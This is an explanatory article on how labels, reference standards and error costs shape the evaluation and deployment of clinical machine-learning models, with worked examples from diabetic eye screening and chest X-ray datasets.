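# Ground truth, the cost of errors and accountability in clinical machine learning

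## Labels, errors and their costs

Clinical machine learning uses computer models that learn from the records and images of past patients to make predictions about new ones. Hospitals use or test such models to find cancers on scans, to warn that a patient on a ward may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and to decide who should get extra care. To build most of these models, developers collect past cases, attach an answer, called a label, to each one, and let software adjust the model until its outputs resemble the labels. The best available method of deciding whether a patient has the condition is called the reference standard, and machine-learning researchers call its result "ground truth".

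Hospitals usually can't provide labels as reliable as the term "ground truth" implies. A label may be one doctor's reading of an image, a billing code, or a death that a different treatment would have prevented. So a model can match its labels and still be wrong about patients. How much that matters depends on what a wrong output leads someone to do. Hardly anyone thinks a missed cancer and a needless scan are equally bad, for example.

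### How a model learns from labels

A supervised model, meaning one that learns from labels, takes in data about a patient, such as the pixels of an X-ray or a list of blood results. It typically returns a number between 0 and 1, which users read as a probability of disease. During training, a formula called the loss function measures how far each output is from its label, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce that distance. Developers then test the finished model on patients they kept out of training, called the test set, and again compare its outputs with the labels. A harder test, external validation, uses patients from other places or periods.

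The test labels usually come from the same source as the training labels. If that source tends to label faint shadows as pneumonia, the model learns to do the same, and the test counts those answers as correct. Gitau (2026) makes this point in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, using the example of bone marrow cells that experts classify under a microscope. An accuracy of 94% is useful evidence of how well the model agrees with one group of experts on one sample, but it does not show that the model is right about 94% of cells.

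Clinical labels come from a handful of sources:

- A specialist looks at the image or record and gives an answer. Another specialist might give a different one.
- Software pulls a diagnosis out of a written report, which a radiologist wrote for a colleague and not for a computer.
- Billing codes show which diseases a hospital charged for. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, note that hospitals have incentives both to under-report and to over-report.
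- A committee's consensus definition turns symptoms and measurements into a diagnosis. For one form of dementia, dementia with Lewy bodies, a validation study found that the international criteria caught 83% of patients with the disease and cleared 95% of those without it, according to Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*.
- A pathologist examines tissue from a biopsy. This is often the strongest label available, though the needle can miss the tumour, and doctors mostly take biopsies from people they already suspect.
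- Time passes and the patient dies, recovers or develops the disease. Treatment in the meantime may have changed which of these happened.
- Doctors rate the output itself, as when they grade a language model's advice.

Errors and inconsistencies in labels are called label noise. More data does not necessarily average out these errors, because they can be systematic. Chen and colleagues use the example of heart disease labels drawn from phrases in clinical notes. Women can have different symptoms of acute coronary syndrome and receive delayed care as a result, so the notes, and any labels made from them, may be wrong more often for women. Proxy labels are a separate problem, because they can be recorded accurately and still measure the wrong thing, as when a developer uses the cost of a patient's care to represent the patient's need for it.

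### Measuring a model against its labels

This paragraph assumes that the labels are right. Once a model's output is converted to a yes or a no, sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. Both are defined for patients whose true condition is known, but a doctor with a flagged patient doesn't yet know the truth and wants to know how likely that patient is to be ill. The positive predictive value (PPV) gives this probability. It is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

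The table applies a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 1,000 patients.

| Ill patients among 1,000 | Ill and flagged | Ill and missed | Healthy and flagged | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% | 90% |

The model is identical in every row. When only 10 patients are ill, eleven of every twelve alarms are false, simply because there are so many healthy people to be wrong about. Screening programmes work under these conditions, while developers often train and test on data with a much larger share of ill patients. Accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, stays at 90% throughout and gives no hint of the problem. (A "model" that flagged nobody would score 99% when 10 patients are ill.)

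Two further measures apply to the risk score itself, before anyone turns it into a yes or no. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them turn out to be ill. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 women whose data had not been used to build it, 434 of whom had cancer. But its predicted risks were too low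 on average, and 23% more women had cancer than those risks implied.

Kappa measures agreement, corrected for the amount expected by chance, and researchers mostly use it to compare human experts with each other. Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 scans and each calls 10 abnormal, but only 5 of those scans are the same. They agree on 90 scans, while two readers who each called 10% of scans abnormal at random would agree on 82 on average. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.44.

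### When the reference standard is wrong

A reference standard with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity is better than many that hospitals rely on, but it can still produce many false labels. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, it finds 90 of the ill patients and wrongly labels 45 of the 900 healthy patients as ill. A third of the 135 positive labels are therefore false.

Among these patients, a perfect model would flag the 100 who are ill and nobody else. Evaluators who have only the reference standard's labels would see 135 positives, find that the model flagged 90 of them, and report a sensitivity of 67%. They would also count 10 false positives, which are the ill patients the reference standard missed. A model that copied all the reference standard's mistakes would score 100% on both sensitivity and specificity, even though in use it would miss 10 ill patients and raise 45 false alarms.

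The distortion grows as the disease gets rarer. The perfect model would appear to have 95% sensitivity if 500 of the 1,000 patients were ill, but only 15% if 10 were.

Sherwin, who works at GE HealthCare, gives the general formula behind this arithmetic and rearranges it to calculate a test's real performance from its apparent performance. In one of his worked examples, an apparent sensitivity of 76% becomes 91% after correction. The correction requires that the reference standard's error rates are already known and that the test and the reference standard make their mistakes independently. Sherwin considers independence a reasonable assumption when the two work by different mechanisms, as a scan and a symptom checklist might.

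It is much harder to defend the assumption that test and reference err independently when the test is a model trained on the reference standard's own labels, because the model learns to reproduce those labels, including their mistakes. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that an imperfect reference can raise or lower measured accuracy, depending on whether test and reference tend to err on the same patients. In simulations reported in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. Comparing a trained model with an older test, using the training labels as the reference standard, seems to fit that description quite well.

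### From the cost of an error to a decision threshold

A risk score does nothing until someone decides how high is high enough. The decision threshold is the predicted risk above which the model's users act, and it follows from how bad each kind of error is. Say a patient has probability $p$ of being ill. If doctors act (treat, biopsy, operate), they are wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost of acting is $(1-p) \times C_{FP}$, where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive. If they hold back, the expected cost is $p \times C_{FN}$, where $C_{FN}$ is the cost of a false negative. The two are equal at

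$$p^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

and above that risk acting is the cheaper choice. The rule is an old one: Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, trace it to a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, who wrote it as harm divided by harm plus benefit.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two errors' costs. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. It is 0.5 if they are equally bad, and Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* that many developers use this value by default. Their examples of treatments that need a different threshold are statins, which call for a low one because they do little harm to people who turn out not to need them, and major cancer surgery, which calls for a higher one.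 The threshold can exceed 0.5, as it does when *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same derivation to donor kidneys. That paper treats wrongly keeping a kidney in the normal sequence of offers as twice as bad as wrongly taking it out, which puts the threshold at two thirds.

"Cost" here means harm of any kind, and it depends partly on how well the treatment works. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of those who take it. Its benefit outweighs its harm only for patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, that threshold would fall to 5% without any change to the model.

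With a threshold in hand, evaluators can score a model by its net benefit. For $n$ patients, with TP true positives and FP false positives,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

The last fraction equals $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$, so it converts false alarms into an equivalent number of true positives. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 ill patients per 100 with no false alarms. A model should beat two crude policies, acting on everyone and acting on no one (which has a net benefit of zero).

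ADNEX passes this test narrowly. At a 10% threshold, it flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 women with benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for every woman would have had a net benefit of 0.43. Per 100 women, the difference is equivalent to finding about 1.4 more cancers or avoiding about 13 needless advanced operations. This is a smaller gain than an AUROC of 0.91 might suggest.

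The cost ratio can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and each false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm. Model A has 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity; model B has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Ill and missed | Healthy and flagged | Accuracy | Harm if a miss counts 5 | Harm if a miss counts 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 45 | 92.5% | 195 | 1,545 |
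| Model B | 10 | 180 | 81% | 230 | 680 |
| Flag everyone | 0 | 900 | 10% | 900 | 900 |

At a ratio of 5 to 1, model A is better (net benefit 0.061 against 0.054). At 50 to 1, model B is better (0.086 against 0.069), and model A is worse than flagging everyone without a model. Model B becomes the better choice above a ratio of 6.75. If the models returned risks instead of yes-or-no answers, users could lower the threshold as misses became more serious, and the ranking might change.

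Which real system performs best can also depend on the costs assigned to errors. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, tested three language models on 200 synthetic cases modelled on patients at Nigerian primary health centres. A different model came out best under each of three cost tables. When needless referrals had a high cost, the best was a small model that had told 77 of 100 emergency patients to go to hospital that day, when they needed to go at once. When missed emergencies had a very high cost, referring everyone immediately beat all three models. The study comes from a company that sells triage software, and half its cases are emergencies, so the rankings deserve little weight. But the sensitivity to the cost table follows from arithmetic and would show up in other data too.

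Accuracy cannot register any of this, because it counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each. In the table above it prefers model A at every ratio. AUROC leaves costs out for another reason: it looks only at the order in which a model ranks patients. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave AUROC untouched, while a man with a 40% risk of aggressive prostate cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and would probably skip the biopsy. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, found a milder version of this in predictions of hospital deaths. AUROC was higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the predicted risks were badly calibrated for African American patients and nearly right for white ones. (The sample was too small to generalise from.)

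Chen and colleagues call AUROC potentially misleading, and Gitau prefers measures built on PPV and sensitivity when the disease is rare. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUROC properly measures ranking and misleads only people who expect it to show whether a model is useful. They also object that the usual alternative, the area under the precision-recall curve, leaves out correctly cleared patients. Their position looks right, provided that anyone who reports AUROC also reports calibration and net benefit.

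### Who sets the costs

Van Calster and colleagues argue that the ratio of harms has to come from medical judgement, since no dataset contains it. They warn against the common shortcut of picking the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, because that treats the two as equally important. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. A surgeon using the 5% threshold accepts 19 needless advanced operations for each cancer patient who gets the right one, compared with 1.5 at the 40% threshold.

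Patients may weigh errors differently from health professionals. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between a standard CT scan for bowel cancer and an enhanced one. The enhanced scan would find one more cancer per 5,000 people but produce more false alarms, each leading to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false alarms to find the extra cancer, and the median patient accepted 4,250.

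The patients' figure of 4,250 needless procedures for one cancer found is hard to take at face value. It was the highest on offer, and 27 of the 72 patients in the analysis refused to trade at all. The researchers had told participants that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in 1 case in 500, so 4,250 needless procedures would mean eight or nine perforations. Taken literally, the figure would even favour replacing the standard scan with colonoscopy for everyone, which would find the remaining cancers at roughly 3,160 needless procedures each.

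Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, used a different design and found a very different ratio. They asked 1,018 UK adults to choose between imaginary screening programmes, and in the answers a false negative weighed only about ten times as much as a false positive. This is probably partly because the choices listed deaths separately, and each death weighed more than a hundred false positives. Researchers have to define what a "miss" includes before they can estimate its weight.

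Patients' preferences still matter, but this does mean that a survey average is a poor thing to build into software. In *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) object to any built-in threshold, because patients weigh the two risks differently and a fixed cut-off decides for all of them. A doctor and patient can make their own choice from a calibrated risk, but a model that reports only "positive" has a threshold already built in, and often no one at the hospital knows what relative weighting of the two risks it implies.

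Language models that give recommendations have this problem in a less visible form. Liu and colleagues gave four open-weight models, all fairly old by 2026, the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's diabetes risk was high or low. When the prompt didn't state how bad each kind of error was, the models flagged between 51% and 72% of the women without diabetes, a balance of errors that nobody had chosen. The researchers then used three different phrasings to state how much worse a miss was than a false alarm, or the reverse. The answers shifted in the right direction in both cases for only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing. Telling such a model what the patient cares about may not help much either. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) found that language models mentioned patients' stated preferences in their reasoning but did not adjust their recommendations in proportion.

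### How an error reaches a patient

A wrong output hurts someone only if it changes what people do. Most obviously, a false negative can delay or prevent treatment. It can also leave a patient worse off than no test would, because someone with a negative result may dismiss later symptoms. False positives lead to needless treatment or to further tests that carry risks, such as the bowel perforations described above. In Gitau's example, a model assigns a 52% probability that a bone marrow cell is of the kind that indicates myeloma, a blood cancer, but reports only the most likely label. That report may contribute to a decision to start the patient on chemotherapy.

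The harm from diverted attention is harder to see. Each false alarm takes up a nurse's time, a scanner slot or a hospital bed, and staff who have dealt with many false alarms respond less to the next alarm. The harm may fall on a different patient, about whom the model made no error. Counts of false positives and false negatives omit this harm, so the total cost includes it only if someone has already put it into $C_{FP}$.

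Patients can be harmed even when the model's output is counted as correct. Screening finds some cancers that would never have troubled the patient. The biopsy confirms cancer, the case is labelled as cancer, and the model's output counts as a true positive, but the patient gets treatment they didn't need. Many wrong outputs do no damage because a clinician notices them, although clinicians sometimes accept a machine's wrong answer when their own judgement would have been better (automation bias).

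Several parties affect the result. The developer chooses the labels and usually the default threshold. The hospital decides which patients the model runs on, who sees the output, and whether anyone compares it with what happened later. The clinician sees the patient and can overrule the model, at least in principle. Regulators decide how much evidence a developer must produce before selling a model. Gitau considers the division of responsibility between clinician, developer and institution unresolved in both law and ethics. A badly chosen threshold is an awkward case for all these parties. The patient it harms may find no malfunction, because the model estimated the risk correctly and the cut-off was where somebody had set it, perhaps years earlier.

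## Diabetic eye screening and labels from expert panels

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. It can lead to blindness, and treatment works best before the patient notices anything wrong, so guidelines recommend regular screening for people with diabetes. Someone photographs the back of each eye, and a trained grader looks for signs of damage. No blood test or biopsy can show whether the grader was right, so developers who want a model to do the grading have to treat experts' opinions as the truth, at least at first.

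Many graders use a five-step scale: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. An eye with only microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels, visible as red dots) counts as mild, and haemorrhages usually make it moderate. The line between mild and moderate matters most, because most guidelines advise another photograph in a year for eyes with mild or no retinopathy, and closer follow-up or a specialist for anything worse. Graders also look for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. An eye with moderate or worse retinopathy, or with signs of macular oedema, is "referable".

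If screening misses a patient's disease, the patient may go untreated for a year or more and lose sight. A false alarm takes up a specialist appointment, but the specialist will normally see that the eye needs no treatment. Screening programmes therefore choose low decision thresholds, and how low depends on how scarce specialists are.

### Majority votes

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, described the Google model that made this application famous. They trained it on 128,175 photographs, each with three to seven grades from a pool of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees. For the main test they used 9,963 photographs from American screening clinics. Eight ophthalmologists graded each one, and an image counted as referable if at least half of them judged it so. On images clear enough to grade, the model had an AUROC of 0.991.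 At a threshold suited to screening, its sensitivity was 97.5% and its specificity 93.4%.

The eight ophthalmologists were unanimous on 85.6% of the non-referable images but on only 19.6% of the referable ones. On average, 78% of them sided with the majority on a referable image, so a typical panel member would have had a sensitivity of about 78% against the panel's own vote. The model's sensitivity against that vote was much higher. Gulshan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may do worse on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would overlook. A test scored against the panel's majority vote couldn't have shown this.

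They also tested where extra grades help. More grades per training image made almost no difference, but the results were clearly worse when they cut the average number of grades per image from 4.5 to one in the tuning set, which developers use to compare versions of a model. This is plausible because random mistakes can partly cancel out over 100,000 training images, while a mistake in the tuning set penalises whichever version got that image right.

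### What discussion added

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) focused on those evaluation labels. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 new photographs independently, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed, a process called adjudication. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussion. The table compares everyone's grades with the adjudicated grades on whether an eye had moderate or worse retinopathy. Of the 1,813 gradable images, 210 showed it.

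| Who graded | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Single ophthalmologists | 75–76% | 98–99% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 84% | 98% |
| Single retina specialists | 74–82% | 99% |
| Majority of three retina specialists | 88% | 99% |
| Google's improved model | 97% | 92% |

On average, each of the three specialists missed about 23% of the diseased eyes. Their majority vote missed 12%, which discussion then found. The majority grade was "no retinopathy" for 22 of the 25 images that the vote missed. Discussion changed 113 grades and made 97 of them more severe.

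Many of the errors were oversights. A specialist reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the adjudicated grade. In 69 the voters had missed microaneurysms, and in 39 the dispute was over whether a mark was disease or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. Other errors arose because the grading scale's definitions were unclear in places. The specialists agreed on more precise definitions as they graded, and said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than clinics normally do.

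In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that an adjudicator's label is just one more expert opinion, which might change with a different adjudicator. Krause and colleagues had no second panel to compare with. Their three specialists also helped set the standard they are measured against in the table, so they would probably score worse against an outside panel.

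Adjudicating all 1.7 million training images would have cost far too much, so the team adjudicated 3,737 of them (0.22%) and used these only to choose settings such as image resolution. A microaneurysm could fill one pixel or less at the 2016 model's resolution, but filled about seven at the new one. When the researchers scored models against majority votes on detecting mild or worse disease, higher resolution seemed to help by only about 1%. When they scored against adjudicated grades, higher resolution raised AUROC from 0.952 to 0.984. The voters had overlooked many microaneurysms, which probably hid most of the benefit of a model that could detect them.

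Krause and colleagues conclude that a small adjudicated set substantially improves a model. On moderate or worse disease, AUROC rose from 0.942 for the 2016 design to 0.986 for the new model. But the new model also had about 13 times as many training images and a newer architecture, and no experiment separated the effects of these changes from the effect of the adjudicated set. The resolution result supports a narrower claim, that better labels help developers tell which changes improve a model.

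The model's high sensitivity came with false alarms: it missed 6 diseased eyes but flagged 123 eyes that the panel had graded below moderate. Of those 123, 75 had mild retinopathy, so most of the false alarms were for eyes one grade below moderate.

### A reference standard with better instruments

Google's graders, whether they voted or discussed the images, looked at the same flat photographs as the model, so discussion couldn't reveal a swelling that a photograph didn't show. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem when they tested IDx-DR in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Because of the trial's results, IDx-DR became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician reading the image.

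The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care offices. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training, then took two pictures of each eye for the model. A certified photographer then took stereoscopic pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, along with an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures the retina's thickness. Three experienced readers at an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without access to the model's output. The reference therefore still involved a vote, but the readers had more information than the model and had played no part in building it.

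Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the model flagged 173 of them, including all 16 with proliferative retinopathy. It cleared 556 of the other 621. The trial reported 87.2% sensitivity and, after correcting for deliberately recruiting high-risk patients, 90.7% specificity. Another 40 participants had no completed reference grade. If the model had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the 75% the trial had to rule out. The manufacturer paid for the trial, and Abràmoff had a stake in the result as the system's inventor, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

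A nearly identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test in which experts graded the same flat photographs that the model saw. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the richer reference standard, the novice photographers and a less selected group of patients, and the trial can't say how much each contributed. It does show how much a photograph can hide. OCT found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, and the expert readers had identified only 6 of them from their stereoscopic pictures. (The model flagged 16 of the 19, perhaps partly because of other damage in the same eyes.)

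A system's measured sensitivity also depends on the grading rules. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review of such systems, reports that a Dutch study of IDx-DR found a sensitivity of 79% to 91%, depending on the grading standard. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Mermel (2021) sensibly proposes using words like "accuracy" and "sensitivity" only for comparisons with a widely accepted standard or a close proxy for patients' outcomes, and otherwise reporting only "agreement".

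Even so, 87% is not a poor result. Earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues found that ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined on schedule.

### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Eye graders at least share a well-established scale and look for specific marks. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) studied a looser judgement of how ill intensive-care patients are. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital each rated the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), using six numbers such as heart rate, blood pressure and drug doses. Their agreement was only fair (kappa 0.38).

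The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all eleven on 2,600 patient records from a different dataset. Agreement between pairs of models averaged a kappa of 0.26, and for the worst pair it was no better than chance. One consultant had put 2 of the 60 patients in the middle category and another had put 22 there. Each one's model reproduced that consultant's ratings fairly well, but the two models had a kappa of only 0.27 with each other. A hospital would have ended up with quite a different model depending on which of these two doctors labelled its data.

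In a majority vote among eleven consultants choosing from five categories, a rating can win with three votes, and the result may not reflect how any of them judges patients. To compare models trained on individual and combined ratings, Sylolypavan and colleagues used records from the last hour before patients either left intensive care alive or died there. They counted A as the correct answer for survivors and E for those who died. A model trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants scored 0.25 out of 1. A model trained on the majority vote of only those consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well scored 0.44, better than almost every model trained on a single consultant's ratings.

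They conclude that developers should drop inconsistent experts before voting, but the evidence for that is weak. The training set had only sixty cases, few of them rated E. The scoring treated "relatively stable" as a prediction that the patient would leave within the hour, so it marked consultants down for answering the question they had been asked. A model can also reproduce a crude rule more easily than a subtle one, so the selection may favour raters who apply simple rules over better raters. In a further test that used five hours of data per patient and looser cut-offs, the selected group's advantage nearly vanished. The evidence that the eleven models diverged is stronger.

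Majority voting did better in *CytoCrowd* (Si, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), where four pathologists marked and classified cells in 446 images and a senior pathologist then settled the final labels. Voting matched the senior pathologist's classification for 90.3% of correctly located cells and beat five more elaborate methods of combining the labels. However, the senior pathologist worked from the other four's annotations, which probably favours the majority. The 90.3% figure also leaves out disagreement over whether a cell was there to classify, and all four pathologists had marked the same cell in only 11% of cases.

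### Keeping the disagreement

Voting and adjudication both end with a single answer. A soft label keeps the split instead. Suppose five of eight ophthalmologists call an image referable. The majority label is 1, while the soft label is 5/8, or 0.625. A common loss function for a model that outputs probability $q$ when the label is $s$ is

$$L = -s \ln q - (1-s)\ln(1-q)$$

With the majority label, an output of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 and an output of 0.625 has a loss of 0.47, so training pushes the model towards near-certainty about an image that the panel disagreed about. With the soft label, the loss is 1.16 for an output of 0.95 and 0.66 for an output of 0.625, which is the lowest possible loss.

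Evaluators can also keep the panel's split. Suppose eight ophthalmologists divide five to three in favor of "referable" on each of ten images, and a model calls all ten referable. The model scores 100% against the majority vote. If evaluators instead compare it with one randomly chosen panel member for each image, it scores 62.5% on average. The lower figure is the chance that the next ophthalmologist would agree with the model, which a patient might well want to know.

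Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases on which experts agree and cases on which they split, because disagreement among experts can hide a model's weakness. If each expert has only a 60% chance of siding with the majority on any image, even a good doctor will almost never score 80 out of 100, and someone guessing at random will score only a little lower than the doctor. They checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, comparing Google's Gemini 3 with three other radiologists. In spotting medical devices such as tubes, the model scored 0.75 on F1 (a measure that combines PPV and sensitivity) and the other three radiologists 0.72 where the five had split three to two. Where the five were unanimous, the model scored 0.76 and the other three 0.98.

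Some disagreement between experts reflects real ambiguity, which is the argument for treating it as information. Some eyes are on the border between moderate and severe retinopathy, and a model that gives such an eye a score of 0.6 lets users apply their own decision threshold. Sylolypavan and colleagues add that differences between consistent experts may be clinically useful, and that taking a vote discards them.

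But the share of experts who vote for a diagnosis isn't the probability of disease. More than half of the 193 disagreements involved missed microaneurysms or possible artefacts. If three of eight doctors notice a microaneurysm, it is still either there or not, and a soft label would teach the model how often doctors overlook things. Experts can also be unanimous and wrong, as when swelling shows up only on OCT, and then there is no disagreement for a soft label to preserve. Someone also still has to decide whether to refer the patient. It seems best to adjudicate first, since a second look resolves many disputes, and to keep soft labels for the cases on which experts still disagree. Richer imaging, even on a small sample, would catch more shared mistakes than either method.

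### The Google system in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists when Google's researchers took their system there, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that results typically took one to two weeks. The model could in principle return a result within ten minutes.

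Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. The main problem they found was that the system would not grade poor photographs. This is a form of abstention, in which a model gives no answer on an uncertain case and passes it to a person. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which is hard for someone without a car or paid time off. Nurses spent time retaking pictures and resented sending away people whose eyes looked healthy to them. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one clinic screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

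Rejection rates had been much lower in most earlier tests. In Gulshan and colleagues' French test set, only 3 of 1,748 images were ungradable. In the IDx-DR trial, the model gave no result for 4% of participants, but staff could retake pictures several times and nearly a quarter of patients needed eye drops to widen their pupils. Gulshan and colleagues' American set was closer to clinic conditions, with 12% of images not fully gradable. Clinics have to deal with such images too, and when Gulshan and colleagues counted them as referrals, specificity at the screening threshold fell from 93.4% on fully gradable images to 84.0% on the whole set.

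Abstention still protected patients. In the IDx-DR trial, 10 of the 33 people whose images the model rejected had more than mild disease, so clearing them by default would have been dangerous. But each refusal also creates a burden, and in Thailand it didn't fall on the people who set the image-quality threshold. The Google team responded by working with local staff on new procedures, such as letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases. Many nurses liked the system when it worked, and some hoped it would support their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss.

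A later, larger prospective study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, with a regional retina specialist checking every image as a safeguard. Measured against adjudicated grades, the model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists 84.8%, at nearly equal specificity (95.4% and 95.5%). The clinics referred 31.5% of all patients, for retinopathy, ungradable images or poor eyesight.

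That is good evidence that the model can grade as well as local specialists under real conditions. The study had no comparison group and its main results concern grading, so it doesn't show whether the model saved anyone's sight. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, call the wider benefits, such as more patients acting on a referral, "implied but unproven". They also point out that patients may have no specialist to go to after a referral.

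### Deployment by 2026

HIT Consultant (2024) reported in October that Google was licensing its model to partners in India and Thailand. Google says the model has supported more than 600,000 screenings. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, is in more than 1,000 clinics by its maker's count, and that the maker accepts liability by contract. Both companies' counts measure use rather than benefit to patients.

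The best evidence of benefit so far concerns attendance. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial called ACCESS, in which an autonomous system raised screening completion among young people with diabetes to 100%. For patients who would otherwise have had no eye examination, a model that misses one case in eight is a large improvement. Usable pictures remain difficult to get in Thailand, and MDedge reports similar trouble in primary care at Temple University's health system in the United States.

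Autonomous use also removes a way of noticing mistakes. In the Thai study, a specialist looked at every photograph, so the researchers could count the cases the model missed. In an ordinary clinic with an autonomous system, a patient whom the model wrongly clears goes home and may not come back for a year. The staff are unlikely to discover such errors unless the clinic pays someone to regrade a sample of the cleared images.

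## Chest X-ray datasets labelled from radiology reports

Google had to pay ophthalmologists to grade eye photographs, but hospitals already have archives of chest X-rays, each with a radiologist's written report. Three research teams built large public datasets by using software to turn these reports into labels. ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, CheXpert has 224,316 from Stanford Hospital, and MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Dozens of teams have trained models on these datasets, so any flaw in the labels can affect many models.

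### How software turns a report into labels

A report usually has a "findings" section, which describes the image, and an "impression", which summarises what matters most. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version of the NIH dataset. Software searched both sections for the names of eight conditions (the later version covers 14), and handwritten grammar rules removed those that the radiologist had ruled out or mentioned with doubt. In the phrase "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", for example, the rules identify all three conditions as absent, whereas a simpler search might do so only for the first.

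The team checked the software on about 2,400 hand-annotated reports from another source. The software had a positive predictive value of 90% and a sensitivity of 91%. The check didn't involve looking at any X-rays, so these figures measure only how well the software extracted what radiologists had written.

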